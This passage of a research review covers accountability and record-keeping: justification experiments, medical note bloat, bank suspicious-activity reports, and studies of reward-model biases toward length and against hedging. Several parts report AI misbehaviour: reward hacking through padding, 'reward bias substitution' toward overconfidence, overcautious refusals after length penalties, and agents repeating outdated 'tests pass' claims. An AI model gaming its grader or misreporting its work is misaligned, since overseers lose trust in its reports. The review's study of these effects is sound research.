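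The process group's poor accuracy is surprising because, in all three groups, people who reported using the recommended practices more often were more accurate. Using these practices may be a less reliable sign of good forecasting when people earn points for it than when they choose to do it freely.

Several details weaken the result. The gap between average forecasts grew over the season, but the difference between individual forecasters was small and statistically significant on only one of two accuracy measures. The outcome group received an accuracy score whenever a question closed, while the process group learned the answers but didn't see its accuracy scores until the end, so better feedback may explain part of the gap. A separate group with no accountability had the worst score, 0.411, but Chang and colleagues did not assign people to it at random, and its members received no training.

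Later work has not settled whether outcome or process accountability is better. Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, pooled nine experiments, including the tournament, and found no significant difference overall. Outcome accountability did better on complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation, and process accountability did better on simple ones, by almost a full standard deviation. This split is less reliable than it looks, because only three experiments counted as simple, a single point on the rating scale separated simple from complex, and the task rated least complex was inventing ideas for new products. The results also varied widely within each category.

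Requiring people to justify their judgements does not always affect their accuracy. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), participants learned to estimate how poisonous invented bugs were from features such as leg length. In 20 of 250 training rounds, chosen at random, some participants had to explain their estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it. Across two experiments, with 144 and 110 participants, the explanations neither improved nor harmed accuracy. They only made people slightly less confident immediately afterwards. People who gave better explanations weren't noticeably more accurate. The pressure was mild, however, since nobody faced an interview.

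Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, suggest why laboratory results may not carry over to workplaces. Experimenters usually ask people to justify their methods without saying what a good method would be, so participants don't know their audience's views. Employers tend to publish guidelines, which employees can follow to satisfy their audience whether or not the guidelines suit the case. An AI agent whose instructions include a company checklist is in the same position as these employees.

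Judging only outcomes also causes problems. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying for services before receiving them.

### Testing the same effects on agents

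A short search found no versions of Tetlock's experiments with language models. The closest study is *Audit Without Verification* (2026), in which six agents handle successive stages of a supply chain and each files a report. The experimenters plant a defect at one stage and test whether any agent escalates it, varying a paragraph about whether responsibility is individual or collective. They do not vary what the agents know about their reader or when the agents have to give reasons.

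If Tetlock's results on timing hold for AI agents, an agent's justification will be more one-sided after it acts than before. Simply comparing the two would be unfair, because an agent that has acted may have seen the results and have good reason to be confident. Researchers could instead copy a session at the moment of decision. In the rate-limiting task, they could ask one copy for the arguments for and against a token bucket before it chooses, and ask another just after it chooses but before it runs anything. They could give a third copy a choice made by coin toss and present it as the copy's own. If it defended that choice as firmly as the other copies defended theirs, its reasons could not have produced the choice.

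The test also needs copies of the agent whose prompts don't mention a reviewer. In people, taking a position led to simpler thinking only when they expected to defend it. If these copies became as one-sided as the ones told about a reviewer, the likely cause would be the earlier text in their context, and dropping the demand for justification would not help.

The prediction about known audiences is that an agent will shift its recommendation towards a reviewer's stated preference, for instance for fast delivery or extensive testing, even when the evidence is the same. If agents resemble Tetlock's participants, the shift should be larger when they write out their reasons before making a recommendation. The prompt has to describe the reviewer without telling the agent what to argue, because *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that explicit instructions to support or challenge a view influenced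 models far more than the user's stated belief did.

As in the grade-prediction experiment, researchers could add irrelevant facts to a task and check whether they change an agent's decision more when it expects to explain itself. If the tournament's results on judging people by process or outcome carry over to agents, agents judged on their explanations will write more persuasive ones without doing better work. Telling an agent in a prompt how it will be judged is a weak test of this, and training it to satisfy the grader would be a much stronger one.

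Some experiments on agents measure process separately from outcome, though they don't ask the agents to account for themselves. *CXBench* (2026) ran seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated settings. The agents reached the right outcome in 69% of runs, but they both reached it and followed the required process in only 14%. *One Step at a Time* (2026) tested software that gives an agent its procedure one step at a time. The share of answers that were both correct and reached by the procedure rose by 6.5 percentage points for a small model. Larger models also followed the procedure more closely, but their answer accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4.7 points. Enforcing a good process can help weaker agents and slightly hold back stronger ones, as it can with people.

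### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Tetlock's participants who expected a conversation rated their nervousness at 4.30 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.11 for the others. They were also more embarrassed and enjoyed the experiment more. An AI agent asked to justify itself has no such conversation to dread, so the request can affect its behaviour only through what the model learned in training to write after such a prompt.

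Models learn from human writing, which includes many examples of people defending their decisions, so a model might reproduce the pattern that Tetlock found. But if a developer has trained a model to list counterarguments in every answer, the timing of the request might make no difference. The result could vary between models, or change when a developer updates one.

Even if agents closely matched human averages, the cause could be different. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents moved towards their partners' choices about as much as people did, but showed little of the mutual adjustment found in human pairs. The agents' statements about who was responsible were also largely unrelated to how they had compromised.

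The wording of a demand for justification may affect both people and models. Patil and colleagues point out that "justify your views" and "help us to understand why you see things as you do" send a person very different signals about respect and suspicion. A model may also respond differently to the two wordings, but for unrelated reasons, so researchers who test only one could mistake an effect of phrasing for an effect of accountability.

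Tetlock and colleagues scored notes that participants believed were confidential, not the justifications they expected to give their partners. An agent's reasoning trace is the nearest equivalent to those notes, but a reviewer or grader may read it too. An experiment on agents would therefore have to score the trace and the final message separately, and vary whether the agent is told that someone will read the trace.

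## Field records from medicine and finance

Most accountability experiments last an hour or so, and nobody has to use the records afterwards. Doctors and banks have worked under reporting duties for decades, and their software counts what they write, copy and open. These counts cover ordinary work on a very large scale. But pay, law and technology often changed together, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one reporting requirement.

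### Longer notes with less typing

Doctors in the US write a progress note after each outpatient visit and usually one a day for each hospital patient. Colleagues use the notes to continue treatment, and insurers use them to check what the doctor charged. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) counted the words in 2.7 million outpatient notes from Oregon Health & Science University. The median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018.

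Where possible, the researchers also compared each note with the same author's previous note on the same patient. In 2009, 47.9% of the words in a typical note repeated the earlier one in the same order, rising to 58.8% in 2018. Multiplying the median note length by the median repeated share suggests that repeated text roughly doubled, from about 190 words to 380, while new text grew from about 210 words to 265.

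By 2018, doctors typed only 29% of the text in their notes. They copied 15%, and the other 56% came from templates, which contain stock phrases and pull in items such as medication lists and laboratory results. Templates contributed nearly four times as much text as copying, although complaints about long notes tend to focus on copying.

### Errors in copied text

*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) examines 60,127 notes from the same university's medical intensive care unit. Residents, doctors in training, wrote most of the documentation there. Attending physicians, who supervise them, wrote much shorter notes.

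| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Residents: median length in characters | 9,196 | 11,092 |
| Residents: copied text | 42% | 56% |
| Residents: templated text | 36% | 33% |
| Residents: typed or dictated text | 18% | 9% |
| Attendings: median length in characters | 1,775 | 1,807 |
| Attendings: copied text | 5% | 5% |

Residents wrote longer notes on days when they had more notes to write than usual. If they had to type everything, a shortage of time would have made their notes shorter. Attendings used the same software in the same unit and their notes hardly grew, so billing rules and the ability to copy can't be the whole explanation. However, attendings could probably keep their notes short because residents were also writing notes.

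One reviewer checked 180 randomly chosen resident notes from 2022 for errors, of which 173 remained in the final analysis. The reviewer saw only the copied text and compared it with sources such as medication records, scan reports and signed orders from the previous 24 hours. The reviewer found 521 errors, about three per note, and 86% of notes had at least one. Of these errors, 61% were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was receiving. Another 28% were statements that contradicted the record, and 11% were outdated statements.

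Longer notes did not contain more errors in total. This is a little surprising, because they had a larger share of copied text and gave the reviewer more text in which to find mistakes. A weak relationship might not have shown up in this sample. Only outdated statements became more common as the copied share rose, and that correlation was modest (0.22).

The study can't show that copied text is less accurate than typed text, because the reviewer never checked the typed text. Some of the information counted as omitted may also have been in parts of the note that the reviewer couldn't see. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that copying preserves statements after they stop being true.

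*Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* (Payne, Keller and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study, used a different standard and found less cause for alarm. A typical hospital note in Seattle was 66% similar to the previous day's. Two physicians judged whether the repeated text might mislead anyone. One saw at least a minimal risk in 26% of 88 pairs of notes, the other in 17% of 29 pairs, and neither found a major risk. One note judged risky still listed an MRI scan as planned, although the scan's results appeared elsewhere in the same note.

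### Billing, liability and habit

Rule and colleagues found that notes for visits billed at level 4 were 28% longer than those for level 3, which pays less. Sicker patients need both more care and more explanation, so payment rules account for only part of this gap. *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* (Lee, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from 100 hours of observation and interviews with 15 surgeons and other clinicians. One surgeon had built the standard template to include every financial and legal requirement. Another doubted that certain details were required in operation notes but added them because the hospital's billing staff were convinced they were and kept sending messages.

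People can therefore keep records to satisfy a stricter rule than the one that exists. Fear of blame has a similar effect. *Note bloat* (Mehta, Rattan and D'Cruz, 2025) describes British dentists who record everything in great detail in case of a complaint, and who rely on templates until note-taking becomes a box-ticking exercise. This is defensive documentation in the ordinary sense. The three authors work for the dental regulator and for organisations that defend dentists, so they see many disputes. They estimate that notes take a dentist about two hours a day, based on discussions with colleagues.

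The 22 clinicians interviewed for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (Corby, Ash and colleagues, 2025) talked most about lack of time, though they also mentioned liability and payment. One called copying "a survival mechanism", and all of them knew that it introduced errors. All 22 had volunteered while answering an earlier survey on copying, so people with strong feelings about it are probably overrepresented.

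Habit also seems to matter. In the Oregon outpatient data, among authors writing in the same year, notes were 1.8% longer for each year later that the author had joined the university, or 26% longer for a 13-year difference. Trainees also wrote notes 26% longer than other authors. Rule and colleagues don't know why, but newcomers may learn from the long notes already in the system, which would allow the length to persist after the original reason for it has gone.

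### Relaxing the demand in 2021

A change in US billing rules let researchers see what happens when a documentation requirement is removed. Through 2020, the amount a doctor could charge for an outpatient visit depended partly on how much of the patient's history and physical examination the note recorded. From January 2021, doctors could instead choose the billing level based on the difficulty of the medical decision or the time spent.

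*Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain 'Bloated'* (Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues, 2023) examined 1.7 billion notes by 166,318 US clinicians. The average length rose 8.1%, from 4,628 characters in May 2020 to 5,002 in April 2023. The time spent writing each note fell 11.1%, from 5.4 minutes to 4.8. The researchers work for Epic, whose software produced the data. Epic has an interest in showing that its customers write quickly, but less reason to exaggerate the length of their notes.

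Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Electronic Health Record Use After Changes in US Centers for Medicare*, used data from Cerner, a rival system, on 18,392 doctors. A year after the change, documentation took 7 to 16 seconds less per visit, depending on the specialty, compared with the 19 seconds the government had predicted. Even this small saving may not be due to the new rules, because documentation time was already falling before they took effect.

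*Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2025) found that 84% of 87 primary care doctors reported spending less time and effort on the "review of systems", a checklist of symptoms that the old billing rules had rewarded. But their software showed that documentation time, about half an hour per visit, had fallen by only about a minute, and the doctors who felt the most relief weren't those who had saved the most time. The American Medical Association, which campaigns against paperwork, funded the study and employed three of its authors. Still, the doctors reported no such relief for the part of the note that the new rules hadn't changed, which suggests that they weren't simply being positive about the reform. Meeting a pointless requirement may be tiring even when software supplies most of the text.

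The effect of the change is hard to isolate because it applied to the whole country at once, which left no comparison group, and took place during a pandemic. US patients also gained wider online access to their notes in April 2021, which might have led doctors to explain more. The evidence for this is mixed. *Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation*, a review, describes two studies that found longer notes after patients gained access and a third that found an eventual decline.

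Notes most likely stayed long because the new rules changed what doctors had to include without removing anything from their templates. Malpractice law hadn't changed either. Bartelt and colleagues found that organisations whose notes became shorter had cut back on copying and on tools that insert text automatically. Removing a requirement seems to have little effect on note length unless someone also edits the template. About 40% of clinicians shortened their notes, though some would have done so by chance in any three-year period.

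### Notes written by AI

Hospitals now use AI software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, followed its introduction in 14 emergency departments in Virginia. Clinicians chose when to use it, and did so for 26,583 of the notes in the study. Text copied from earlier records appeared in 9.4% of the AI-assisted notes and 18.3% of the others.

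Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI-assisted note but spent about as long editing it as they did a note they had drafted themselves. When each clinician's notes were compared, the AI-assisted ones took a median of 0.17 minutes longer to edit than the ordinary ones. The researchers timed only the work done after a first draft existed, so these figures leave out the time spent composing an ordinary note.

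Surveyed clinicians rated their mental workload at 72 out of 100 before the software was introduced and 32 afterwards. Only 25 of 329 clinicians answered the first survey and 15 the second, and all 15 used the software, so the size of the drop means very little. More importantly, the study did not check whether the notes were accurate, whether they left anything out, or whether the software had invented anything. Less copying should mean fewer outdated statements, but a newly written sentence can also be false, and there is no earlier note to trace the mistake to.

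### Suspicious activity reports

US banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime or an attempt to avoid other reporting rules. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), banks and other businesses filed 4.3 million of them in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in 2025. In 2025 they also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions, which are required even when nothing seems suspicious. The ten biggest filers accounted for about 45% of suspicious activity reports, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025).

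FinCEN publishes no overall figure for the share of reports that authorities use. Most of its statistics count how many investigations have a report attached. In 2025, 88.6% of the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened had at least one filing about the main subject, if cash reports are included. Only 11.7% of investigations began with a filing. Neither percentage measures how many of the 4.8 million reports helped anybody. If investigators open a few thousand cases a year, every case could have a report attached and nearly all reports could still go unused.

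According to FBI figures, about 20,000 suspicious activity reports named people under FBI investigation in the five programmes that FinCEN lists, which include financial crime and terrorism. That is roughly 0.4% of the year's total. The share of reports that are used must be higher, since hundreds of other agencies can search the database and a report may become useful years later.

A better-known estimate comes from the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks and wants lighter reporting duties. Its *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) reported that law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of reports at the banks that kept track. That figure excludes cases where investigators read a report without contacting the bank. Authorised users ran 63.9 million searches in 2025, most of them through their own agencies' systems.

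Low use of the reports doesn't prove that banks file defensively, because a bank can't know which honest suspicion will match a future case. The form has no question about motives, so the evidence is indirect. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025, including one against TD Bank, while US law protects banks from civil lawsuits over the reports they file. In Takáts's model, this imbalance drives banks to report everything. However, Gara and colleagues' study of Italian banks showed that pressure from a regulator does more than create noise.

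### What banks need not document

The clearest official evidence of excess paperwork comes from regulators' attempts to stop it. In October 2025, FinCEN (2025) and four other US regulators answered common questions about suspicious activity reports. They said that a transaction close to the $10,000 threshold for cash reports is not enough on its own to require one. Banks also don't have to record why they decided not to file, and if they choose to, a short statement will usually do.

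In another answer, the regulators stated in 2025 that banks have no duty to carry out a separate review of a customer after every suspicious activity report. In October 2000, FinCEN had suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, to spare them from filing constantly. Over time, people came to read this suggestion as requiring the reviews. The regulators had not changed the law, so banks had been doing this work because of an interpretation.

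According to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*, John Hurley, the Treasury under secretary responsible, acknowledged banks' complaint that documenting decisions not to file suspicious activity reports had become "increasingly onerous". But in Mondaq's *New FinCEN FAQs Clarify Certain SAR Filing Requirements*, lawyers still called such documentation "a prudent practice". This is reasonable advice for a single bank, because a paragraph in the file takes little effort to write and could help if an examiner later questions the decision.

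FinCEN went further in 2026, withdrawing a 2020 proposal to collect identifying details on many more cross-border payments (Law360, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*). In November, it proposed that banks no longer have to re-verify a business customer's owners each time the customer opens another account. Gayed (2026), in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, an investment newsletter, cites FinCEN's estimate of 5.46 million such account openings a year by businesses of all kinds. It is too early to know whether banks will do less, because the latest filing totals cover fiscal year 2025, which ended the month before the October guidance.

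### Who opens the record

Writers often assume that nobody reads their records. A nurse practitioner in the study by Lee and colleagues felt sure that nobody would read a note in full, and put effort into the spoken presentation instead. Mehta and colleagues believe that most dental notes are read only by their author.

Payne and colleagues used hospital software to trace who had opened 250 progress notes and found an average of 16 views per note, excluding views by doctors on the patient's own team. Doctors and other clinicians who make treatment decisions opened more of the notes that were ready before noon, while nurses, who work around the clock, opened them whatever the time. The software recorded who opened a note but not whether they read it to the end. In group discussions, however, nurses and therapists said they preferred detailed notes because they needed to understand the plan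 and explain it to families. They wanted the notes to leave out laboratory and scan results, which they could find elsewhere.

### Fatigue or good judgement

Hospital software also interrupts doctors with warnings about drugs and reminders about tests, and it records whether they follow them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, used three and a half years of these records from 112 primary care clinicians to examine two possible reasons why people ignore so many alerts. One was overload from too much work or too many uninformative alerts. The other was desensitisation, in which people gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times.

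Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a given reminder with each additional reminder in a visit. If that effect compounds, three extra reminders would cut the likelihood by about two thirds. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and responses to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

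Reader fatigue doesn't explain these results well. A doctor who has already decided against a test for a patient learns nothing from a second reminder, and one who receives six reminders in a short visit has to choose among them. The study couldn't rule out differences between patients as a cause, since those who trigger many reminders tend to have more complicated illnesses.

Whether ignoring an alert is a mistake depends on the alert. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that doctors overrode about half of 157,483 drug alerts. Reviewers considered 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate. Override rates alone would not have distinguished allergy warnings from warnings about patients' kidney function, since doctors overrode 77% of the first and 78% of the second. But the reviewers judged 92%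 of the allergy overrides appropriate, compared with only 12% of the kidney ones.

Strictly, fatigue means that earlier work makes a person respond less well to an equally useful alert. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) comes closer to testing this. It analysed thousands of US food safety inspections and found that inspectors cited fewer violations the longer they had already spent inspecting that day. The later restaurants were not noticeably cleaner, so the inspectors had probably become less thorough. They also cited fewer violations when an inspection was likely to run past their usual finishing time, which seems to reflect a wish to go home more than exhaustion. After visiting a place with many violations, they were stricter at the next one, so earlier work can also make inspectors more attentive.

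Companies also use "audit fatigue" for the weariness of staff who face repeated audits. That burden falls on the people who produce the records, and studies of inspectors do not measure it.

### Checking as a ritual

Britain had spread the methods of financial auditing to hospitals, schools and universities, and in *The Audit Society* (1997) the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that much of this checking reassured people more reliably than it informed them. Auditors can rarely inspect all of an organisation's work, so they inspect its system for controlling that work, which gives the organisation a reason to build systems that are easy to audit.

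Power described two ways auditing can go wrong. In decoupling, a special department produces the paperwork while everyone else works as before. In colonisation, the audit changes the work because people come to value what they can document. Decoupling closely resembles performative compliance, and the surgeon's template that satisfies every requirement is a small example. Colonisation is closer to teaching to the test, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example.

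Critics have objected that Power groups too many activities under the word "audit". Humphrey and Owen (2000), in *Debating the 'Power' of Audit*, questioned whether some of the trend was about auditing or about measuring performance more generally. Power's book also relies mainly on argument and examples, so it can't establish how often checking is empty. Most bank reports may never help an investigation, but about one in ten of the tax authority's criminal investigations began with a suspicious activity report, so the reporting is not purely ritual. Power's account is more useful for suggesting what to measure, such as whether anyone acts differently after reading a record.

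### What should carry over to AI agents

The findings about readers should apply most directly to overseeing AI agents. The study by Ancker and colleagues suggests removing repeated requests before trying to reduce the total number. Nanji and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers shouldn't be judged by how often they approve, since approving nearly everything is sensible for some kinds of action and dangerous for others. The emergency departments' experience suggests that having a machine write the record won't free up the person who has to check it.

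Unofficial requirements should also accumulate for AI agents, because people write their instructions. After one incident, a company might add a line requiring a security statement and never remove it. A doctor may eventually skip a pointless field, but an agent that follows instructions well will fill it in every time. Someone would need to review the instruction file periodically and delete lines whose output no reader uses, much as hospitals would have to edit their templates.

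Doctors copy text from earlier notes because typing takes time. Agents don't have that reason to copy, but they could still make the same errors. In a long session, an agent may run the tests, report that they pass, change the code again and then repeat the earlier report in its final message. The log records the time of each action, so a program could flag the claim as outdated if the last edit came after the last test run. Hospitals have no such simple way to date every sentence in a note.

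The effects of billing levels and fear of lawsuits depend on human pay and law, so their size can't be used to predict anything about an agent. These pressures may still affect the company that uses the agent. A manager who worries about liability can demand longer records from an agent for the same reason that a dentist writes them, but with much less effort.

The 2021 billing change is the hardest case to apply to AI agents. Agents have no old template to edit unless an operator has given them one, so deleting a requirement from their instructions could shorten the next report immediately. But if training has made a model wordy, its reports may stay long even after the requirement is deleted. Researchers can test this by giving copies of the same agent the same task with and without the requirement. The American reform had no such comparison group.

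## Training experiments on answer length

When graders slightly prefer longer answers, training a language model on their preferences can make it habitually write longer answers. Researchers have studied this effect in detail, but almost always with answers to questions rather than agents' reports.

### How a small preference grows

The earlier formula for predicting raters' choices from a reward model's scores, known as the Bradley-Terry model, also works in reverse. If raters choose answer A over answer B with probability P, the scores that best fit their choices differ by

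r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose raters compare many pairs of equally good answers, one 100 tokens long and the other 200, and choose the longer one 55.7% of the time. (A token is a word or part of a word.) A reward model that fits these choices scores the longer answer about 0.23 points higher (ln(0.557/0.443)).

Let β be the weight of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. If training continues until the model can gain nothing more, the chance of each answer becomes

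new chance ∝ old chance × e^(score/β)

Suppose the language model originally wrote each answer half the time. With β = 1, it ends up writing the longer one 55.7% of the time, exactly as often as the raters chose it. With β = 0.1, it writes the longer one 91% of the time, and with β = 0.04, 99.7% of the time, even though the raters only slightly preferred longer answers.

The effect can repeat at greater lengths. If a 300-token answer is added that scores another 0.23 points higher, and all three answers are equally likely at the start, then with β = 0.1 the trained model writes the longest answer 90% of the time and the shortest 1%. The raters never saw a 300-token answer, so its high score is only the reward model's extrapolation.

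Real training stops well short of this limit, and real answers also differ in quality, so a short answer still wins if it is better by more than 0.23 points. But Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that adding text is easier for a model than reasoning better, so training tends to favour adding text.

### The 2023 experiments

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from this kind of training was an increase in length. They trained Llama-7B, a small early model, on three sets of preferences. In WebGPT, people had compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a model had written both replies in a conversation, and the one from the more helpful prompt was marked as preferred without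 anyone comparing them.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer was longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain unrelated to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

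The researchers measured how much of the score gain was unrelated to length by sorting answers into 20-token bands and comparing scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but only 0.02 within bands, or about 2% of the gain. That figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training fell into the same band. In a second run, a stronger penalty on change kept the lengths closer together, and the share was 15%. Stack's figure may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

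The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

score = 1 − |length/L − 1|

L is the target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of that length scores 1 and an answer half that length scores 0.5, regardless of content. The table shows win rates against the same model before this training, and they were about the same for the two rewards.

The language models that picked the winners may also favour long answers, but that doesn't fully explain the result. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the original model, the WebGPT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons. Training on the length-only reward produced shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, that won 56%. The researchers suspect that training for length while keeping the model close to its original behaviour taught it to write more descriptive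 answers. Some of the extra length was therefore probably useful.

Length mattered most on WebGPT, even though the raters' preference for longer answers was weakest there. The WebGPT reward model matched the raters' choices on only 61.5% of pairs, so it had learned little about what they valued. Yet when it scored several answers to the same question, the correlation between score and length was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models made confident predictions on only a small part of the data. These were mostly pairs where the raters had preferred the longer answer, plus some where they had preferred the shorter one but the reward model confidently picked the longer.

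Removing the imbalance from the data had mixed results. On WebGPT, it lowered the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. It worked well on Stack, where the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and beat those from standard training in 57% of comparisons.

### Reward models since then

Developers have since tried to remove length bias from their reward models, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, March 2026) tested one reward model from 2023, built on the language model DeBERTa, and four recent ones that scored well on a public benchmark.

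The experiments used school mathematics problems, because a correct solution can be short or long without becoming less correct. For each problem, a language model wrote a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words), and a much more verbose version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that ignored length would score the short and verbose correct solutions above the wrong one equally often.

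| Reward model | Concise correct solution scored above the wrong one | Verbose correct solution scored above the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model did no better than guessing when the solutions were of similar length. Its score of 83.7% on the verbose versions therefore shows a bias towards length rather than an ability to recognise correct mathematics. The four newer models had the opposite bias. The AllenAI model could usually identify a concise correct solution but did little better than chance when that solution was padded.

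Fein and colleagues' attempt to correct the bias suggests that any decline in quality from the rewriting was not the main reason for the lower scores. They found the direction in each reward model's internal representation that separated verbose solutions from concise ones, and removed it. The AllenAI model's accuracy on verbose solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and its accuracy on concise ones hardly changed. Skywork-Llama-8B improved by only about two points.

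The newer models penalise length only on some tasks. On RewardBench2, which has a much wider range of prompts, all four still tended to score longer answers higher, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, but longer answers to those prompts may be better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports a more informative comparison of different answers to the same prompt, using general requests to a chatbot. There, the correlations for the newer models ranged from −0.06 to 0.13, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 in the 2023 experiments. The prompts and models were different, but a drop this large suggests real progress.

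Finished chatbots still vary a great deal in how much unnecessary text they write. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models 304 prompts that needed very short answers, such as a question about Australia's capital or a request for a one-line command. They counted the characters beyond a minimal sufficient answer, and the typical excess differed by a factor of about ten between models. This kind of test can't separate the effect of reward models from that of other training or the developer's instructions.

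### Lower scores for admitting doubt

Fein and colleagues also tested how the five reward models scored expressions of uncertainty. They compared "The answer is X" with the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reward model should score a hedged correct answer above a wrong one, but adding the hedge reduced how often the models did so by an average of 22.6 percentage points across four sets of questions. The drop was 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the newer ones.

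On multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the confident one higher more than 99% of the time. There were exceptions on other questions, such as one set of general-knowledge questions where the AllenAI model scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

Lamparth and colleagues cite research that traces this penalty to human raters, who tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty. If so, training turns a mild preference among raters into a strong one, as it does with length. Removing the hedging direction from the reward models cut the average penalty to under two points for every model, with almost no loss of accuracy on RewardBench2. This kind of bias therefore seems easier to correct than a tendency to agree with the user, for which the same method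 did not work.

### A penalty on length

The obvious remedy for long answers is to make length costly. Lamparth and colleagues tried this by replacing the reward R with

R − λn/100

where n is the number of tokens in the answer and λ sets the cost. With λ = 8, an answer that is 100 tokens longer has to be 8 points better to earn the same score.

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. At each step, the language model wrote four answers of up to 256 tokens to the same prompt, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. They used three values of λ and repeated each 600-step run four times.

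The researchers then had the trained models answer 1,000 trivia questions and state how likely each answer was to be right. The table also includes MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
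| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened answers by 17%, as intended, but the models became less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. Their stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the penalty a success. Without the penalty, the same training barely changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty must have caused these problems.

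When a penalty stops one easy way of scoring well from working, training may shift to another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that hedges add words and also lower the reward model's score, so when length is penalized, dropping them raises a model's reward in two ways.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence came from additional mistakes rather than bolder language. Leaving out hedges doesn't obviously explain why a model would answer more trivia questions wrong. The researchers did not directly test whether higher confidence earned more reward in these runs. Results at λ = 8 also varied widely between runs, with a 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy of 29% to 52%. The experiment clearly shows a harmful side effect in one small model, but the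 size of the effect could be very different elsewhere.

Other length penalties have had other side effects. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues (2025) in which models trained with a similar penalty eventually became overcautious and refused too many requests. Wang, Du and colleagues' penalty, described earlier, made answers shorter but also less likely to win comparisons.

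Brevity could also encourage agreement. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. Disagreeing with someone usually requires an explanation. In the training experiment, though, the length penalty did not significantly change how often models gave way when a user questioned their answer.

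### Why a fixed test set misses the shift

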